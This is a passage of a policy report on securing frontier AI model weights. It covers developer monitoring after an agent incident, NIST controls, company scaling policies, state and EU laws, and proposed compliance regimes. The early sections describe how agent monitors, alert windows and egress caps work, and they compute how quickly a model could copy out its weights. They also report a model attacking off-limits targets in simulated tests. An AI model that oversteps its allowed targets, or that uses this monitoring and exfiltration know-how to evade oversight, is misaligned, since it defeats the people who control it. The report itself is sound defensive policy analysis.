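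OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company responded to the Hugging Face incident by pausing frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use internet tools, then deciding case by case what could resume. Model-written code must now run in a more strongly isolated environment. OpenAI also reduced standing privileges and designed its new network controls so that one compromised program can't open a path to the internet. In mid-August, a significant number of research workloads were still on hold because they didn't yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company held back a large training run until 28 August.

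OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated reviewers. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, an overhead similar to that of confidential computing during training.

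An agent could send 450 GB over a 1 Gbit/s link in an hour, more than enough for the 250 GB compressed copy of a trillion-weight model. Under a 1 Mbit/s cap, it could send less than half a gigabyte. Monitoring with an hour's delay therefore works much better with a tight egress limit.

Anthropic built a detector for its high-risk tests. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the detector blocks the action before it runs, ends the task, and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to block internet access by default, keep access keys out of the test environment, and check the environment's configuration before every test.

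Both companies are also trying to make agents less likely to misbehave. In September OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after off-limits targets in 56% of one set of simulated tests, while its newer model, Astra, never did. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, and good behaviour in a simulation is weak evidence of how an agent will behave on a real network. Anthropic says it saw nothing in its own pre-release testing to suggest misbehaviour as severe as that in the incidents. A developer therefore can't treat such testing as equivalent to a background check, and has to limit what an agent could do if the tests were wrong. Thiergart (2025) thinks no containment would hold a superintelligent AI forever, but that strong containment would gain time.

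Many of these changes apply existing NIST controls. Reducing standing privileges is a stricter use of AC-6, and blocking traffic by default is SC-7(5), which is in NIST's moderate and high baselines. This is good evidence that developers mainly need to apply existing standards properly, although detectors that read a model's internal activity have no close equivalent in NIST's catalogue.

### Whether the baselines cover agents' accounts

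NIST's technical controls apply to agents fairly well. Least privilege covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", and account management (AC-2) covers accounts that belong to software. But the control for verifying the identity of services and applications, IA-9, is in none of the three baselines, so Anthropic's requirement that internal services verify each other goes further than the high baseline.

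The personnel controls don't fit agents. PS-3 requires an organisation to screen individuals, and PS-6 requires those individuals to sign access agreements. An agent has no criminal record to check and no career to lose if it breaks an agreement. Anthropic found that ordinary approaches to access and monitoring weren't built for the number of agents it was using.

An agent that works alone for hours is also poorly described as acting on behalf of a user. If it inherits all of a researcher's permissions, it can open everything the researcher can, much faster and without a break. The log may record only the researcher's name, which would make it hard for an investigator to tell whether the researcher or the agent copied a checkpoint.

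Rules for two-person approval should also say clearly whether an AI agent can be one of the approvers. NIST's explanation of AC-3(2) refers to "two authorized individuals", which suggests people, but a developer in a hurry might let an agent give one of the approvals. If two people each wrongly approved 5% of harmful requests, and their mistakes were independent, both would approve only 0.25% of them. Two copies of one model with the same error rate would tend to make the same mistakes, so both could approve close to 5%.

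NIST's planned overlays for agents could cover some of this, but an overlay for clusters would need its own rules. It could require each agent to have its own account, with an expiry time and a named person responsible for it. It could also limit the agent to fewer permissions than that person has, and bar it from approving access to weights or changing its own limits. These changes would require no new hardware for most operators and would slow researchers much less than a ban on interactive coding.

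## Who should set the controls and check them

Someone has to write a rule that bars AI agents from approving access to weights, and someone else has to check that it works. People who would leave both jobs to the developer say it knows its own systems best and can change a control within days of finding a problem. Supporters of a standards body want a common standard that companies and outside experts have debated, so that auditors and customers can compare developers. Those who want the state to take on these jobs argue that the public would bear much of the harm from a theft, and that only a law can bind a company that does not want to take part.

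### Security tied to what a model can do

The largest developers publish policies that call for stronger security once a model develops certain dangerous abilities. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale and recommends roughly SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research and SL4 for one that could fully automate a research team's work.

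The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs security controls before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI lists kinds of control, such as access management and outside audits, instead of using RAND's levels.

Outsiders can't easily compare such commitments. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found the frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on at least six different sources, including NIST's catalogue, SOC 2 and RAND's levels.

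Anthropic used its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASL). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic promised strong protection against most would-be thieves, including criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees. The standard covered states that attacked broadly but not those that targeted Anthropic specifically.

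Anthropic's version history (2026) includes a non-binding October 2024 list of planned ASL-3 controls. To get temporary access to weights, employees would need a hardware device, a stated reason and a colleague's approval. Anthropic also planned to use fake weights as bait for intruders and to sweep its offices for listening devices.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers the standard covers. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. By contrast, RAND's SL3 includes an insider threat programme, and RAND rated bribery as a highly feasible route even for criminals. Anthropic made the change openly and published a marked-up copy. But the episode illustrates a weakness of self-regulation, because a developer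 that sets its own standard can relax it just before having to meet it.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had amended it three times by the end of May. The table gives the parts most relevant to model weights.

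| What the model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that theft of the weights won't make individuals and small teams more dangerous |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than past ones | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Probably security roughly in line with SL4 |
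| Automate the work of large research teams | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical development work | Probably roughly SL4, plus protection against employees with the highest access |

RAND's SL4 appears only in the right-hand column, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its security while others carried on, the least careful companies might set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if all its close competitors have strong protections that it has yet to match. Google DeepMind similarly warns in its framework that one company's precautions are worth much less if others don't adopt them, and OpenAI reserves the right in its own to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

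The rewrite also dropped fixed lists of controls for future models because Anthropic found them too rigid. A developer would instead have to argue that its protections are good enough against particular attackers. This leaves room for better methods, but Anthropic admits that two companies may have very different ideas of a good argument. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge the arguments of all frontier developers.

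Anthropic's own arrangements fall well short of that. It publishes a risk report every three to six months and sets public security goals that it calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". An outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the research automation threshold and the public version omits important information. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures, but the reviewer could confirm that every report came out on time without finding out whether a thief could copy the weights. Version 3.2 added a useful check: the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can now request outside reviews and has to approve the reviewers.

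GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomes the new reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account. It worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments, though it prefers honesty about limits to promises that a company won't keep. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays harsher criticism from Nathan Calvin, who objects that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. Calvin also says that the weaker framework Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy has no binding rules on models used inside the company. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety.

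He added another in November. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights. It set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying he could extend it if he was "not satisfied" by January.

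This is probably the best evidence for leaving security to developers, because Anthropic made a real sacrifice that no law required. But it has clear limits, since Amodei alone decides what would satisfy him and a rival is free to carry on training. Anthropic also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that this was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. Many of these may have been minor, but finding so many suggests that a company with several security certificates can still overlook a lot.

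Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough either. In the same essay, he called for laws that would require risk assessments and independent audits and let regulators block training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* points out that such laws would go further than the self-policing agreement Anthropic and other companies signed with President Trump.

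### What governments require

The main laws and policies differ a great deal in how much they say about security.

| Law or policy | Status | What it specifies about security |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Controls, and a minimum range of attackers |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure of the developer's own practices, and a duty to follow them |
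| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Mainly disclosure, as in California |
| Illinois' audit law | State law | Outside checking |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | Orders the Defense Department to write a framework | Topics to cover, with the controls to follow |
| US AI Action Plan | Policy, not law | A level of attacker: the most capable states |

The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. A developer can demonstrate compliance by following the code of practice. A developer that follows the code states which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The code also lists controls, including a register of every copy of the weights, strong encryption, confidential computing, background checks and limits on the rate of output. A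 developer can replace most of these with other measures that achieve the same objective, much like NIST's compensating controls.

This code is the most detailed of the six, but it doesn't specify how skilled an insider the developer has to stop, or require protection against a determined state. It also exempts any model less capable than one that anyone can download. Open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months on average, so the code could stop requiring protection for a frontier model fairly soon after its release.

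California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own controls. It applies in full to companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. A company can therefore make compliance easier by promising less.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If an accelerator costs $2 an hour, a control that slows 100,000 of them by 1% costs more than $1 million a month, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to accept slower training, though bad publicity may matter more. The law also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, but theft of weights qualifies only if it leads to death or injury. Covert copying of the weights by a foreign intelligence service would probably not qualify.

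New York's law follows California's fairly closely but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois's law emphasizes audits. An audit is most useful when the auditor applies a demanding standard. If the developer wrote the standard itself, a customer may learn little more from the audit than from an ISO 27001 certificate.

Federal policy aims higher but is less complete. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and says that centres running models for military and intelligence work must resist attacks by the most capable states. The defence act orders standards for the cyber and physical security of AI that the Defense Department buys. These standards must cover risks such as insiders, tampering and theft, and the department must put them into its contracts. An export rule from January 2025 would have restricted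 exports of the most advanced closed weights and set security conditions for the places where companies stored them. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, so it no longer provides a baseline.

### RAND's four compliance models

Mitch and colleagues studied how security rules work in American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. They proposed four arrangements for frontier AI and rated each one themselves.

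| Arrangement | Who has to take part | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want to serve the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
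| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

Under government standards, a developer would register its models and fall into one of three tiers according to the computing used in training. Developers above 10^26 operations would have to write a security plan against state attackers, and government teams would try to break in. Serious failures would bring fines of $10 million or more, and possibly another $5 million a day until the developer fixed them. That daily fine is slightly more than it costs to run 100,000 accelerators for a day at $2 an hour each. The regulator could also halt training, and staff could report violations in confidence.

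The computing threshold would become outdated. If better algorithms kept halving the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with about an eighth of the computing. That developer would then fall into the middle tier, which requires only baseline controls. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold or judge models by what they can do.

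Federal authorisation would extend FedRAMP to model developers. Mitch and colleagues point out that a developer can currently offer a model to agencies through an approved cloud without applying the full set of controls to the environment where it built the model, and the extension would close that gap. Their highest tier, for models that handle Secret and Top Secret data, would require the equivalent of SL5. No developer is known to have reached SL5, so agencies would have to wait, accept weaker security, or commission a special site of the kind RAND has designed.

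An industry body could write standards that reflect how clusters really work, and companies might feel more responsible for rules they helped to write. But it would have to persuade developers to join, which gives it a reason to set weaker standards. Under the fourth arrangement, all standards would be voluntary. The government would help to develop them, share intelligence, and let developers use its penetration testers and vetting programmes. This help could also be valuable under the other three arrangements, since a private company can't easily get it elsewhere.

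### How rules have failed in other industries

Self-assessment worked poorly in the cases Mitch and colleagues examined. The US health department at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to judge their own protection of patient records. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department let contractors declare that they met its cybersecurity rules, but audits in 2019 found that some lacked multi-factor authentication. Many contractors now need an independent assessment before they can win work.

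Independent checks can also fail. Some of the scanners that certify companies handling card payments missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. FedRAMP was so slow to approve cloud services that some agencies used unapproved ones. At one point the health department had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, or about one for every 17,000. A frontier AI regulator would have far fewer companies to inspect, so even a small expert staff could get to know each one well.

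Rules also go out of date. Reviewers found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and the legal authority for its chemical plant security programme lapsed in 2023. The electricity industry ran its own voluntary standards for years, but some companies didn't follow them fully, and in 2005 Congress gave the industry's standards body the power to penalise those that didn't comply.

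Mitch and colleagues also heard that detailed rules can turn security into a box-ticking exercise. In their example, a university keeps dangerous chemicals in one building on an open campus. A rule requiring a fence would make the university enclose the campus, even though better locks on the building would do more. A cluster operator could face a similar problem if a standard required inspection of all internal traffic. Rules that specify only the result avoid this problem, but assessors then need the expertise to judge whether a plan is good enough.

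These cases are better evidence about compliance than about security. Mitch and colleagues say there was too little public data to establish which arrangement best prevents breaches. They also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI developers, so they may have underestimated some practical difficulties.

### How a voluntary text becomes binding

A government buyer can require a private company to follow NIST's publications, though NIST itself can't. An agency or procurement rule cites the NIST text, the contract repeats the requirement, and the supplier must meet it or give up the work. The law firm summary *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* cites two examples. SP 800-53 reaches contractors through federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP, and SP 800-161, the supply chain guide, applies to particular purchases. The firm thinks NIST's draft on AI data centres may reach contractors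 the same way once it is final, and may influence ordinary commercial contracts too.

This route is faster than passing a new law, and it uses the government's buying power to reach companies that might ignore a recommendation. Its main weakness is incomplete coverage. A contract for a service that answers an agency's questions may not mention the cluster that trained the model, and a developer that sells nothing to the government can ignore the requirement. The wording can also shift the burden of security from one company to another. The law firm observes that NIST's draft treats security as a shared responsibility but puts more emphasis on the data centre's operator than on its tenants or the model's owner. If a contract copied that emphasis, a developer renting a cluster might assume that the operator was protecting its weights.

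*The Invisible Backbone*, from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes broader government powers. It argues that the President should declare AI a critical infrastructure sector, as energy already is, because a flaw in one widely used model can spread to everything built on it. The government could then appoint a lead agency and organise the sharing of threat information. ARI also asks Congress to let the executive branch set security baselines, which would apply to developers whether or not they sell to the government.

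### A phased standard for data centres

IAPS proposes a phased standard for both governments and companies to use. It would start with current best practice and later cover state attackers. In the United States, NIST would write it with the defence and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and industry. Governments could require a given level when they buy AI services or license chip exports, and companies could use the standard to reassure investors, insurers and customers.

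Export licences would matter because IAPS expects companies to build many AI data centres outside Western countries, where they would be especially vulnerable. A California law has little power over a data hall rented abroad, but the US government could make accelerator exports conditional on how the operator protects the hardware.

IAPS also wants companies to share reports of incidents and near misses with governments. It notes that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant 2023 breach because it believed the attacker had acted alone and had no link to a foreign government. OpenAI may have been right, but an intelligence agency would have been better placed to judge. Shared reports would also show which controls fail in practice, which would help people who write standards, who now have to rely largely on expert opinion.

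### Writing rules early or late

A standard written too early could make today's compromises permanent, such as leaving traffic inside a cluster unencrypted because current hardware is slow. Several important measurements don't exist yet, such as the overhead of confidential computing across thousands of servers. Anthropic's complaint about fixed lists is reasonable for controls like these, which a company can change in days or weeks.

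Buildings and chips are different because, as IAPS notes, security features are simpler and cheaper to include at the start, and some can't be added later. An operator that builds only for the first phase may therefore own a site that can never meet the requirements of the last. The SL5 draft concentrates on measures with long lead times for the same reason. But it leaves open how much shielding a rack needs, so a detailed rule now could also require the wrong building design.

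A sensible compromise would be to publish the physical and hardware requirements for the later phases along with the first one, even in rough form. Where the right figure is uncertain, the standard could require operators to prepare for an upgrade, for example by leaving space for a second layer of shielding and building a floor that can carry it. That would cost much less than building the shielding at once. The standard could also specify the results that fast-changing controls must achieve, and give every performance exemption an expiry date.

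Someone has to test whether those results are real, or compliance may exist only on paper. An inspector could hire a team to try to steal a file of fake weights, about as large as the real model, using a normal employee's account, and record how far the team got and how long the developer took to notice. This test couldn't reproduce a state's best operation, but it would be harder to pass with good paperwork alone. The developer shouldn't choose the team or be able to hide a failure from the regulator.
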